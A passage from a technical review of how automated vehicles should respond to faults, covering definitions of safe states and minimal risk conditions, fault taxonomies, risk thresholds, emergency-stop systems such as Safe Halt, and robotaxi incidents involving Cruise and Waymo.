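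| ISO 21448 (2021 draft) | The same thing as a minimal risk condition | Yes |
| ISO/TR 4804 | An "operating mode that is reasonably safe" | Unclear |
| Stolte and colleagues | Any state without unreasonable risk | Only if its risk is below the threshold |

The ISO 26262 definition applies only after a failure, so it doesn't cover a fault-free car in fog. It also depends on the term "operating mode", which includes "system off", and that mode is no longer safe without a driver.

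The draft of ISO 21448 has a different weakness. Its minimal risk condition, like the one in J3016, is only meant to reduce risk. A manoeuvre that cut the chance of a fatal crash from 10% to 5% would do that, but few people would call the result safe.

ISO/TR 4804 has separate entries for "minimal risk condition" and "safe state". Stolte and colleagues conclude from this that a minimal risk condition is "not necessarily safe". The report's definition of "fail-safe" supports their conclusion, because it requires a system to achieve both a minimal risk condition and a safe state, which would be redundant if they were the same. However, according to a note in the report, the minimal risk condition "integrates the meaning of avoidance of unreasonable risk". Read strictly, this means a stop with an unreasonable risk isn't a minimal risk condition. But the note is badly worded and may only mean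 that the two ideas are compatible.

The choice of definition matters in practice when a car stops just beyond a blind bend. Under the draft of ISO 21448, the car has reached a safe state. According to Stolte and colleagues, it has reached a minimal risk condition but may not be safe. On the strict reading of the note, it may not have reached even a minimal risk condition. If regulators applied that reading to the UN rules, the manufacturer would have to report the stop as a failure, which would close the gap that SAE found in the reporting requirements.

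Stolte and colleagues' definition seems the most useful of these because it separates where the car has ended up, which an inspector can observe, from the judgment of whether the risk there is acceptable.

### A taxonomy of responses to faults

Stolte and colleagues needed to define "safe state" in order to define "fail-operational" and similar terms, which engineers used inconsistently. Some called a car fail-operational if it kept working just long enough to reach a defined state, while others used the term only for a car that could continue operating normally.

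Their taxonomy starts from a combination of faults, f, which may contain one fault or several. The operability function o(f) describes the system's condition when those faults are present:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified functionality.
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but doesn't provide its functionality.
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

If the system still works, the next step is to compare its available performance with its nominal performance, which is what engineers expect from a system without faults.

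| Term | Faults present? | o(f) | Available performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Not applicable |

A car that keeps driving dangerously scores −1, and so does a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. Stopping scores 0 only if the risk after the stop is acceptable.

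Each label applies to a system with a particular combination of faults. A car may be fail-operational when one camera breaks and fail-unsafe when a camera and a brake circuit break together. To call the whole car fail-operational, engineers would have to check every combination of faults, and 20 separate faults give more than a million combinations. They often assume instead that only one fault occurs at a time. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the taxonomy in the industrial development of a safety-critical system, and that dividing a complex system's problems into distinct faults may not be feasible.

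### Two steering motors

Stolte and colleagues' first example is a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics control the steering. A control unit calculates how much torque the steering needs and divides it between two motors, A and B, which push on the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safety mechanism stops it from producing torque so that it doesn't work against motor B.

Suppose the car needs up to 10 newton metres of steering torque (the numbers are invented). This is the system's nominal performance.

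If motor B can supply 10 newton metres alone, the steering system is fail-operational. This is true even if the two motors could supply 20 together before the fault, because nominal performance is what the application needs, which can be lower than the maximum.

If motor B can supply only 6 newton metres, the same fault in motor A leaves the steering system fail-degraded, provided that is enough to drive safely. If it isn't, the steering no longer keeps the car in a safe state, and the system is fail-unsafe for this fault.

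Motor A behaves the same way in each case. Whether its shutdown is safe depends on motor B, so engineers can't assess the shutdown's safety by looking at motor A alone.

The same applies to a whole car, whose surroundings include other road users. Stolte and colleagues note that other drivers may have to adapt when an automated car pulls over. Their second example is a level 4 ADS, whose performance they measure by how many kinds of trip it can make and how well it makes them. If a fault rules out every trip, the ADS is fail-safe as long as it, or a separate emergency system, can bring the car to a minimal risk condition that is also a safe state. In a footnote, they say they assume the condition has been proven safe, and that proving this for a real ODD requires further research. This is a large assumption, because whether the condition is safe is the main point in dispute for a car in a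 tunnel.

### Where the threshold could come from

The taxonomy depends on a risk threshold but doesn't specify one. One candidate is a "positive risk balance", which ISO/TR 4804 lists as an aim alongside avoiding unreasonable risk. A positive risk balance includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers.

A technology that reduces the number of crashes seems worth having. But ISO/TR 4804 calls crash statistics a "lagging measure" because they become available only after the vehicles are on the road. A good average can also hide a bad result for one group, such as road workers, as can the budgets of Warg and colleagues.

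Koopman and Widen argue that safety involves more than the net amount of physical or monetary harm. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) largely agree, but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for other kinds of harm. They would count damage to things people value, such as mobility and compliance with the law, as harm.

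A second candidate is the competent and careful driver. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

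Regulation 157 doesn't specify what the comparison with human drivers should measure. Nolte and colleagues find that it would allow a comparison of crashes, traffic violations or effects on traffic flow. Unlike the EU's rules, it also doesn't tie the comparison to the system's operational design domain (ODD), so a motorway system could look safer than human drivers just because motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads.

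The comparison with human drivers is even harder for fallback, because humans don't lose forward sensors. The closest equivalent may be a driver whose windscreen cracks in a tunnel. A careful driver would probably slow down and drive out, but nobody has crash statistics for this situation.

German regulation mixes these standards. According to Nolte and colleagues, one passage requires that level 4 vehicles not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic, while another requires tests that can show they are safer than human-driven vehicles. Other passages, read literally, allow no danger at all. One requires that a vehicle be removed from public traffic immediately if its "risk minimal state" creates hazards. Nolte and colleagues call this contradictory, because some risk always remains in such a state. The requirement would make sense with a threshold, since the vehicle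 would have to be removed only if the remaining risk was above the accepted level.

The third candidate is a numerical target, as in Warg and colleagues' budgets for accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed in spring 2026 that guidance on the UN rules should judge unreasonable risk by analysing how frequent and severe a problem is within the declared ODD. This is partly a move towards a numerical target, but the summary of the proposal gives no numbers.

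People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and there may be no single right answer. In 2018, Junietz, Steininger and Winner compared the risks that people accept in other fields with those in today's traffic. They concluded that the acceptable risk depends on which group is affected and on the share of vehicles on the road that are automated. Motorcyclists, for instance, accept a high risk that falls mostly on themselves, but a driver who runs into a stopped driverless car never agreed to that risk.

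Junietz and colleagues considered accident rates per distance travelled, not individual driving situations. A national accident rate doesn't determine whether a car in a tunnel should brake. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, try to connect accident rates to individual situations by using numerical criteria to adjust the limits within which the car plans its path. They simulated a case with a jaywalking pedestrian and a possible rear-end collision with a following vehicle, and found that using criteria for several levels of injury was safer. The car in the tunnel faces much the same conflict between risks ahead and behind.

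### How often, how risky and for how long

A fleet-wide target can still help engineers judge a type of stop if they know how often the cars will use it. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that an ADS needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different degradations. For example, a car that has lost its spare power supply might only have to park at the next exit, while one that is losing its brakes might have to stop at once.

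They also give minimal risk conditions a role in the safety case. The ODD limits what the safety case has to cover, but this helps only if the car stays within the ODD. Minimal risk conditions are a way to make sure that it does.

Kröger and Brettin report that the hierarchy is based on how restrictive each condition is, and that its acceptability depends on how often the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

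A simple way to combine these factors is to multiply the number of stops by the length of each stop and by the rate of serious crashes while stopped. The formula and the figures below are invented for illustration. The figures are for a fleet that drives for 10 million hours, with a limit of one serious crash caused by stops.

| Type of stop | Number of stops | Length of each stop | Serious crashes per hour stopped | Expected serious crashes |
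|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hard shoulder | 10,000 | 2 hours | 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 |
| In a motorway lane | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 1 in 100 | 5 |

The total is 5.4, far above the limit, and lane stops account for nearly all of it even though they are ten times rarer. The developer could arrange for someone to clear each lane stop in 3 minutes, which would reduce their contribution to 0.5 and the total to 0.9. Or the developer could add redundant parts so that only 50 lane stops occur, which would reduce their contribution to 0.25 and the total to 0.65.

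Neither change makes the lane less dangerous. In the version with redundant parts, each half-hour stop still has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious crash, and the rarity of such stops does not protect the people in the car. Stolte and colleagues define safety for a state, which suggests that this stop is unsafe. Under Gyllenhammar and colleagues' factors, it could be acceptable as part of a system that seldom uses it. A regulator who looked only at total risk might approve a very dangerous stop, while one who judged every stop separately might ban a car for something that almost never happens. Setting both a limit for the fleet and a looser limit for any single stop would be sensible.

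Existing rules barely cover the time it takes to resolve a stop. Kröger and Brettin note that under the EU's rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the condition is gone. They find no instructions for when the cause remains and someone has to remove the vehicle.

### When every option is above the threshold

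The main objection to this view is that a threshold gives the car no basis for choosing when every option exceeds it. Kröger and Brettin describe this problem for a remote operator whose car has stopped in a motorway lane after a failure. The operator could try to move it slowly to the shoulder, but the connection might drop halfway, the car might swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving. Both leaving the car in the lane and moving it may therefore exceed the accepted level of risk.

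The taxonomy gives both options −1, even if one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other. A milder version of the problem arises when both options are acceptable, because the car could choose the riskier one and still be in a safe state. Gleirscher and Kugele at least try to rank the options in both cases.

Kröger and Brettin listed almost 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre but worked through only five of them, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They used yes-or-no questions without probabilities, so their results show that this dilemma can arise but not how common it is.

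They suggest that the developer keep the car out of this position by restricting the ODD to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end at an acceptable level of risk, even if the ADS could drive well elsewhere. Brettin and colleagues propose a similar rule for cars that use remote driving. In their example, an ADS reaches roadworks that it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who steers the car through. If the connection fails there, the operator can't control the car, and the ADS is outside its ODD. They would therefore allow remote driving only where the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The safety case then depends on equipment in the car, which engineers can test, rather than on a mobile network they don't control.

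This is a good answer for places that are predictably dangerous, such as a long tunnel without a shoulder. It is less helpful when a normally fine road becomes dangerous temporarily, for example because a crash blocks the shoulder or a lorry is following too closely. Kröger and Brettin's own list of reasons includes combinations of events that nobody imagined or that designers ruled out as too unlikely.

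Restricting the ODD also has drawbacks. Nolte and colleagues warn that overly cautious behaviour reduces mobility and makes the technology less useful. Restrictions can also increase the total risk. In another example with invented numbers, a car avoids a 2-kilometre tunnel by taking a 20-kilometre detour. The car needs a fallback once in 10,000 hours, and the tunnel takes 90 seconds at 80 km/h, so in a million trips it would need a fallback in the tunnel 2.5 times. If ordinary driving leads to one crash per million kilometres, the extra 18 kilometres per trip would cause 18 crashes. Even if every fallback in the tunnel ended in a crash, the detour would cause about seven times as many crashes as it prevented, although crashes in tunnels may be more severe.

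Before excluding the tunnel, a developer should therefore compare the risk of the whole trip with and without it. Excluding it could be safer if the detour is short or the car fails often.

### The tunnel car under a threshold

Suppose the accepted limit for the tunnel car is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash per fallback, and driving to the exit at 40 km/h carries a 1 in 50,000 chance. A half-hour stop in the lane carries a 1 in 200 chance, as in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented.

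The car should then drive out slowly. It is in a safe state while it does so, although it hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. If it stopped in the lane, it would be in a minimal risk condition but not a safe state. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the car is fail-degraded for this sensor fault, whereas a car that could only stop in the lane would be fail-unsafe.

If the tunnel's operators could close the lane and protect the car within 30 seconds, the chance of a serious crash during a stop would fall to about 1 in 12,000. The same car could then meet the threshold by either stopping or driving out, although driving out would be safer.

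If the remaining forward sensors fail before the tunnel exit with a lorry close behind, both options probably exceed the limit, so the threshold can't rank them. The car's developers would have to show that this combination of faults is rare enough to accept, or add another sensor, or keep the car out of the tunnel.

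## Whether a vehicle can find and reach the safest state in time

German law already sets a goal close to the safest possible state. A driverless vehicle that reaches its limits or develops a serious fault must bring itself to a stop in a place that is "as safe as possible". The EU's draft rules of July 2022 set a similar goal, "the safest possible place". Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, points out that developers can't yet derive detailed requirements for a stopping place from published research, because there are no common measures of its risk.

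To meet such a goal, a car has to detect that something is wrong, determine which places it can still reach, compare them, and get to one with whatever equipment still works. Engineers have made good progress on keeping an escape route open and following a route prepared in advance, but they know much less about how to compare two places.

### Always keeping a way out

A planner that checks for collisions only over the next few seconds can choose a collision-free plan that ends just before an unavoidable crash. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, prevent this with invariably safe sets, which contain states from which a car can stay safe indefinitely. A state consists of the car's position along the lane, its position across the lane, and its speed. It is invariably safe if the car can get from it to another invariably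 safe state without a collision.

This definition needs a starting point, and Pek and Althoff use a car standing still behind another stopped vehicle. The car stays free of collisions as long as it doesn't move. They then work backwards in small time steps, first finding every state from which the car can reach that standstill without a collision, then every state from which it can reach one of those, and so on. They prove by induction that every set of states found this way is invariably safe.

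Computing the largest such set usually takes too long for a moving car. They therefore compute an under-approximation, a smaller set that omits some safe states but includes no unsafe ones. It contains the states in which the car has enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead, and those in which it has enough room to swerve into a free neighbouring lane. The room needed for braking is

d = v²/(2a) − v₁²/(2a₁) + δv,

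where v is the car's speed, a its maximum braking and δ its reaction time, and v₁ and a₁ are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, d is zero. The program does a fixed number of calculations for each gap between vehicles, so the computing time is linear in the number of road users. Twice as many vehicles take about twice as long, once the program has predicted where they could go.

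In one example, a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a motorway when another car, travelling at 13.5 m/s, cuts in 15 metres ahead. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The formula gives a minimum safe gap of almost 20 metres, so the first car can't rely on braking if the other brakes hard. It can still swerve, but only if it starts within 0.15 seconds.

Another example compares two overtaking manoeuvres among four other vehicles. Both avoid collisions for the planned 3.5 seconds. The slower one ends at 10.3 m/s, inside the safe set, while the faster one ends at 11.1 m/s, outside it, where the car could no longer stop behind the next vehicle. Computing the set and checking the end state took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a laptop processor. To see how much the shortcut leaves out, Pek and Althoff computed an outer limit for the full safe set, which was never more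 than 3.1 metres from the boundary of the set found with the shortcut.

These results come from proofs and computed examples, not tests in a car. The proofs assume that other drivers keep a safe distance, don't reverse, don't speed up while someone overtakes them, and change lanes only into a lane with the same direction of travel. The program can drop an assumption when someone violates it, but the safe set then shrinks.

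The assumption about following distance matters most in the tunnel. Pek and Althoff consider a driver who crashes into the back of a queue to have broken the traffic rules, so the automated car isn't accountable. A car that has stopped behind another in a tunnel lane therefore counts as invariably safe, even if a lorry is about to hit it. This is a narrower idea of safety than in any of the three views.

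The method handles a known loss of sensor range well. Pek and Althoff place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of what the car can detect, so a shorter range means a lower speed. With a detection range of 30 metres and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the tunnel car can travel at about 70 km/h if it can brake at 8 m/s², or about 50 km/h if it can brake at only 4 m/s². But Pek and Althoff assume redundant hardware and ignore hardware faults, so the car would compute the wrong set if its range shrank undetected.

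*Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (2017) applies a similar idea to lane changes that two cars arrange between themselves. Its method proves an action safe by calculating an emergency manoeuvre that would take the car to a safe state afterwards, even if other vehicles behaved in the worst way predicted. Under their assumptions, both methods can guarantee that the car can reach an acceptable state, but neither ranks the safe states it finds, so they can't identify the best one.

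### A stop planned before the failure

A car whose planner has just failed can't ask it for an escape route. The German research project UNICARagil developed a system called Safe Halt to deal with this, and Ackermann built and evaluated a version of it. It works as follows:

1. During normal driving, the main planner continually prepares an emergency path from the car's current position to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for every point along it.
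2. Safe Halt stores the latest path.
3. When a separate monitor finds that the car can't safely continue its trip, it hands control to Safe Halt.
4. Safe Halt follows the stored path. It may drive more slowly than planned, but it can't exceed the maximum speed or leave the path.
5. Its own sensors look for obstacles on the path, and it slows down or stops if they detect one.

Under the speed profile, the car first brakes quickly to a creep, since a slower car does less damage in a crash. It then creeps to its stopping place and halts gently. The creep has to be slow enough for the simple sensors, but not so slow that it surprises the traffic behind.

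In the tunnel, the danger would come in the first few seconds, because slowing from 80 to 20 km/h with the lorry following as closely as before would use up the whole gap. The planner would need to have allowed for the lorry when it prepared the path.

Ackermann compares Safe Halt with two alternatives. A second complete ADS could take over when parts of the first break, but it would probably also fail in a situation that the first can't interpret. Simply braking to a standstill requires much less equipment, but the car stops wherever it happens to be. Safe Halt can reach a better place without planning a route, so it needs only modest sensors and software.

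Safe Halt doesn't have to keep working after a fault of its own, because the main system ends the trip if Safe Halt fails first. However, both systems share the steering, the brakes, the controller that keeps the car on its path and the software that estimates its position, so all of these have to keep working after a fault.

The project installed Safe Halt in its prototype vehicles and tested it on a closed site. In each test, the car started from a standstill with Safe Halt already in control, accelerated to roughly walking pace, and followed a path about 30 metres long. It stopped for a dummy car, a BMW i3 and another prototype. When someone pulled the dummy out of the way, the car moved on and reached its stopping place. Each plan took about 20 milliseconds to compute. Safe Halt met the target of ten plans per second, although a few plans came slightly late because the computer wasn't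 designed for strict deadlines.

These tests show that the mechanism works in a real vehicle, but they didn't include the hardest step, a handover at normal driving speed. Ackermann warns that switching can be dangerous if the emergency path is far from the one the car is following. The more critical manoeuvres took place only in simulation, and two required functions, including the warning to other road users, were unfinished. Safe Halt also can't recognise traffic lights or apply right-of-way rules, so the main planner has to choose paths that require neither.

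### When perception is the faulty part

The tunnel car detects that it has lost a sensor, but a car whose sensors work may not detect that its software has overlooked a pedestrian.

One safeguard is to check every plan before the car carries it out. *Approach to Maintain a Safe State of an Automated Vehicle* (Popp, Ackermann and Winner, 2022) describes a framework, developed at Darmstadt, that keeps the car in a safe state when its planned behaviour is unsafe. The researchers applied it to the system designs of two research projects, PRORETA 5 and UNICARagil, and it met their safety requirements in both. But Ackermann notes that the check relies on the same perception as the planner, so it could catch a plan to drive into a pedestrian only if the sensors had detected the pedestrian.

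*A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* has a similar limitation if both of its planners rely on the same representation of the road. As Ackermann describes it, the main planner is allowed to stop producing output after a fault, and a second planner, which must keep working, takes over. Developers can therefore use a neural network as the main planner without depending on it for the final stop.

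If the car detects that its perception has failed, it can use what it perceived before the failure. Ackermann describes a method by Xue and colleagues (2019) that replaces the last detected road users with virtual ones, assumes that these behave in the worst possible way, and searches for a way to stop without hitting any of them.

But the old picture soon becomes useless. If a vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the stretch of road where it might be grows to 8 metres after one second and 72 metres after three. The picture also leaves out anything that was beyond the sensors' range when they failed. It may be good enough for a short stop, but not for a 54-second drive to the tunnel exit.

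Safe Halt's separate sensors are a better answer because they provide new information. The car only has to recognise that something is wrong, not diagnose the fault. Safe Halt responds if any of these sensors detects an object in the way, so Ackermann accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real obstacles.

However, the stored path still comes from the main system. If the main perception system locates the edge of the road incorrectly for several seconds before the monitor detects the error, the latest emergency path might lead into a ditch. Safe Halt doesn't check whether the ground along the path is drivable, so its sensors might detect no obstacle and let the car continue.

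### Stopping without electricity

Lightning or an electromagnetic attack could disable all of a car's electronics at once, including Safe Halt. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a system for this case. While the electronics work, a planner repeatedly calculates how hard the car should brake if everything failed in the next quarter of a second. It stores the result as the position of a hydraulic valve. If the power fails, a second valve opens automatically and sends pressure to the brakes through the first, which stays in its last position.

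The car then brakes with constant pressure until it stops. The design assumes that a mechanical lock holds the steering wheel at its current angle, so the planner can predict the car's path as an arc. Because the exact time of a failure is unknown, the planner chooses the valve position with the lowest expected cost over the whole interval.

As the car approaches a railway crossing, the best valve setting changes from one that would stop it before the tracks to one that would stop it beyond them. If the power failed while the valve was moving between the two, the car might stop on the tracks. Beyerer and colleagues therefore add a third valve that switches to a fixed setting, such as full braking, while the first one moves. This addition increases the time needed to compute a plan on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, from about 30 milliseconds to about 120.

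The team tested the parts separately.

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic brake | 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h on a closed site, with anti-lock brakes and stability control off | Stops with the same speed and setting varied by less than 6 metres |
| Path on a tight bend | 50 runs at up to 30 km/h, in a car without the hydraulic brake | Sideways standard deviation below 2 metres |
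| Path on a straight | 36 stops from up to 80 km/h, with a person holding the wheel | Sideways standard deviation of 0.77 metres after 80 metres |
| Planner | Simulated motorway entry and urban left turn | Gentle braking where there was room, harder braking to avoid oncoming traffic |

Beyerer and colleagues consider the sideways error workable, but it may be too large for a narrow lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of the 80-metre stops would end with part of the car over a lane marking. Nobody had built the steering lock, and the team lacked the realistic models of other drivers needed to estimate how many crashes the system would prevent.

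The tunnel car couldn't reach the exit this way. To roll 600 metres from 80 km/h, it would have to brake at only 0.4 m/s², with nothing to correct its steering. But the system could still choose how hard to brake, and a gentler stop would give the lorry driver more time to react.

### How the road determines the backup

A car that must reach a better stopping place needs working steering for longer than one that can stop at once. Herold, Liebler and Winner, in *Power Requirements for a Redundant Automated Steering System for Trucks*, measured how much steering a 12-tonne lorry needs on different roads. They define a safe state as a standstill where other drivers can see the lorry in time and don't approach it at a relative speed of 70 km/h or more. The lorry must not block a tunnel, bridge or junction.

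Researchers used German road-building guidelines to define three classes of road and worked out a demanding route to a safe stop on each. They then drove these routes in a fully loaded lorry and measured the torque, power and energy at the arm that moves its steering linkage.

| Road | Route to a safe stop | Maximum torque | Maximum power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hard shoulder | 1 km of driving and three lane changes | 600 Nm | 75 W | 400 J |
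| With emergency bays | 2 km of driving, two lane changes and a turn into a bay | 600 Nm | 75 W | 500 J |
| With neither | 5 km of driving and a turn into a side road | 1,500 Nm | 300 W | 3,500 J |

If the lorry also has to swerve around something, the first two rows rise to 1,000 Nm and 150 W.

Even the hardest road requires less than a tenth of the energy in a 12-volt, one-ampere-hour battery, which stores about 43,000 joules. The backup motor is harder to provide because it needs two and a half times the torque. It also has to keep working for 5 kilometres, which takes over four minutes at 72 km/h, and another part could fail in that time. The measurements come from one lorry with working steering, so they help engineers size a backup but don't show that it works.

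By these criteria, the tunnel car shouldn't stop in its lane even if the road behind is empty, because it would block the tunnel, so it needs enough steering to get out. A developer who limits the car to motorways with hard shoulders can fit a weaker backup than one who includes country roads.

Herold and colleagues require no backup steering in cities. Speed limits there are below 70 km/h, so they assume the lorry can safely brake to a halt wherever it is. Beyerer and colleagues also expect full braking to be the safest response in slow city traffic on dry roads, although their planner chose gentle braking when a car was following closely.

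*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt that a vehicle can find and reach the safest state in time. Its simulation used about 186,000 starting scenes based on real traffic. In cities, any substantial immediate braking to a standstill led to high collision rates, so the paper calls braking after a lost connection unsafe.

A collision rate doesn't measure how badly people are hurt, and many crashes at city speeds may be minor. Even so, the simulated stops don't meet Herold and colleagues' first requirement, that the stop creates no hazard for passengers or other road users. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), minimal risk conditions rest on the general assumption that less motion means less risk. The simulation suggests that this can be wrong while the vehicle is stopping, and that city vehicles need gentler braking or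 a way to steer out of the traffic.

### Choosing between stopping places

Some planners already rate certain stopping places above others. Ackermann describes one by Svensson and colleagues (2018) that gives a better score to stops outside the flow of traffic. Their first method was too slow to use while driving, so they added a faster one. Emzivat and colleagues (2017) estimate from how far away following drivers can see the car and use this distance to set the speed of the fallback manoeuvre. In the Karlsruhe system, engineers can add a penalty for stopping on a railway crossing even when no train is in sight.

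All of these planners need someone to decide how much worse one outcome is than another. Ackermann wants the choice of stopping place to account for the risk of getting there as well as the risk of standing there, but says measures of both are still lacking.

In an invented example, a damaged car can stop on a narrow shoulder 200 metres ahead, where its chance of a serious crash while it waits is 10 in 100,000, or in a lay-by 2 kilometres ahead, where the chance is 2.5 in 100,000. If each kilometre of damaged driving adds 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 10.2 in 100,000 for the shoulder and 4.5 for the lay-by, so the car should drive on to the lay-by. If each kilometre adds 5 in 100,000, the totals are 11 and 12.5, so the car should stop on the shoulder. The right choice depends on the crash rate of a car with that fault, which developers will seldom know.

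The reason for the stop also affects where the vehicle should stop, because it affects how long the vehicle will stay there. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place on a motorway, but say that its risk can still exceed the accepted level. A place that is acceptable for two minutes while a shower passes may be too risky for a car with broken steering, which could wait two hours for recovery.

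Computing speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. At full speed, the tunnel car has 27 seconds before it reaches the exit, and these systems compute a check or a plan in a fraction of a second. Gleirscher's risk maps have thousands of states, but a faster computer wouldn't supply the missing probabilities.

### Restricting where a damaged car may drive

Developers can avoid some of these comparisons by deciding in advance what a damaged car may still do. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and colleagues (2018) for a restricted operational domain, the part of the ODD that the car can still handle with its remaining equipment. If a sensor fault shortens the car's detection range, the car may continue under narrower conditions and perhaps finish its trip. Koopman and colleagues (2019) suggest dividing the ODD into small parts from the start, such as icy roads or long drives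 at 50 km/h on dry roads, so that engineers can set a suitable driving style for each.

This makes the decision on the road simpler, because the car only has to look up which conditions it can still handle. Engineers can test each restriction before the car goes on sale. But a fault can immediately leave the car outside its new limits. The tunnel car can meet a new limit of 50 km/h by slowing down, but it can't immediately comply with a rule that excludes tunnels, so it still needs a plan for getting out.

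Brettin and colleagues' 2026 proposal would require the car to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, even if the ADS can call a remote operator when it reaches such a limit. An ADS that has just called for help is poorly suited to this, so they propose a dedicated system like Ackermann's. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS.

In one example, both the ADS and the remote operator can handle a German motorway with a limit of 80 km/h in dry weather. Only remote driving, with its dedicated fallback, can handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter. If it started snowing in summer, the ADS could still stop the car as the snow began.

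Brettin and colleagues haven't tested this concept. One of them works for Vay, which develops and operates remotely driven vehicles, although the proposal would restrict what such companies can do. They concede that a system able to stop the car by itself in difficult places is in effect a level 4 system. This removes much of the appeal of remote driving, which developers often propose as a way to avoid the difficulty of building a level 4 system.

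The car also has to detect when it crosses the boundary. If rain gradually becomes too heavy for the fallback system, the ADS or the operator may keep driving without any visible problem until something else fails and the car has no reliable way to stop.

An operator could remotely drive the car out of the tunnel if its remaining sensors were good enough for it to stop safely after losing the connection. If they weren't, the proposal would rule out remote driving, even though leaving the car in its lane might be more dangerous. Brettin and colleagues suggest that an exception may be justified when someone inside or outside the vehicle is in imminent danger, but they leave the conditions for that exception to later work.

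## Whether a stopped vehicle is safe: the record on public roads

Driverless taxis now stop in traffic often enough to provide some evidence on whether a stationary car is safe. In the best-known case, from 2023, the car did some of the worst harm after it had stopped once.

### A car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over with the woman still underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), it dragged her about 6 metres and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

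Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium would have a car leave the lane if it can still steer, brake and detect objects, and Smith ranks stopping on a shoulder above stopping in place. But both assume that the car has a roughly correct picture of its surroundings. Here the car should have stayed in the lane because a person was underneath it, but it lacked that information. Gleirscher and Kugele's planner would have made the same mistake if nobody had listed "person under the car" as a hazard, or if the sensors had missed her.

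The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The company could still test cars with human safety drivers, according to techyes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023). In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. A year later, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, as Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025) reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business soon after.

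Cruise estimated that, before the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme of a few million miles would probably have missed the problem. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 onwards. A fleet with the crash rate Cruise estimated would have, on average, between 0.6 and 6 such crashes over that distance.

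### Stops that block the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service during the outage. It later said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

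Nothing in these cars had broken, and it was reasonable for each car to request help, but too many did so at once. In a hypothetical example where 50 remote workers each take one minute to answer a request, a single car waits one minute, but if 500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last ones wait ten. Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge a minimal risk condition partly by how quickly someone resolves it, and in a mass stoppage that time depends on how many other cars have stopped. A safety case that treats stops as independent events would not account for this dependence.

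Waymo's change should reduce the waiting, but a car that crosses more decisively will sometimes cross when a person would have told it to wait.

A long wait can also turn a temporary stop into a breakdown. According to Silicon Canals, crowds at a fireworks show filled the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and several Waymos stuck in the gridlock ran out of battery while idling. Tow trucks had to remove them.

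Some stops cause trouble without any such emergency. In May 2026, a driver posted a video of herself behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that she sat through ten green lights, with a line of cars behind her, before calling 911, and puts the wait at 50 minutes. Nobody crashed, and the two Waymos were probably at little risk.

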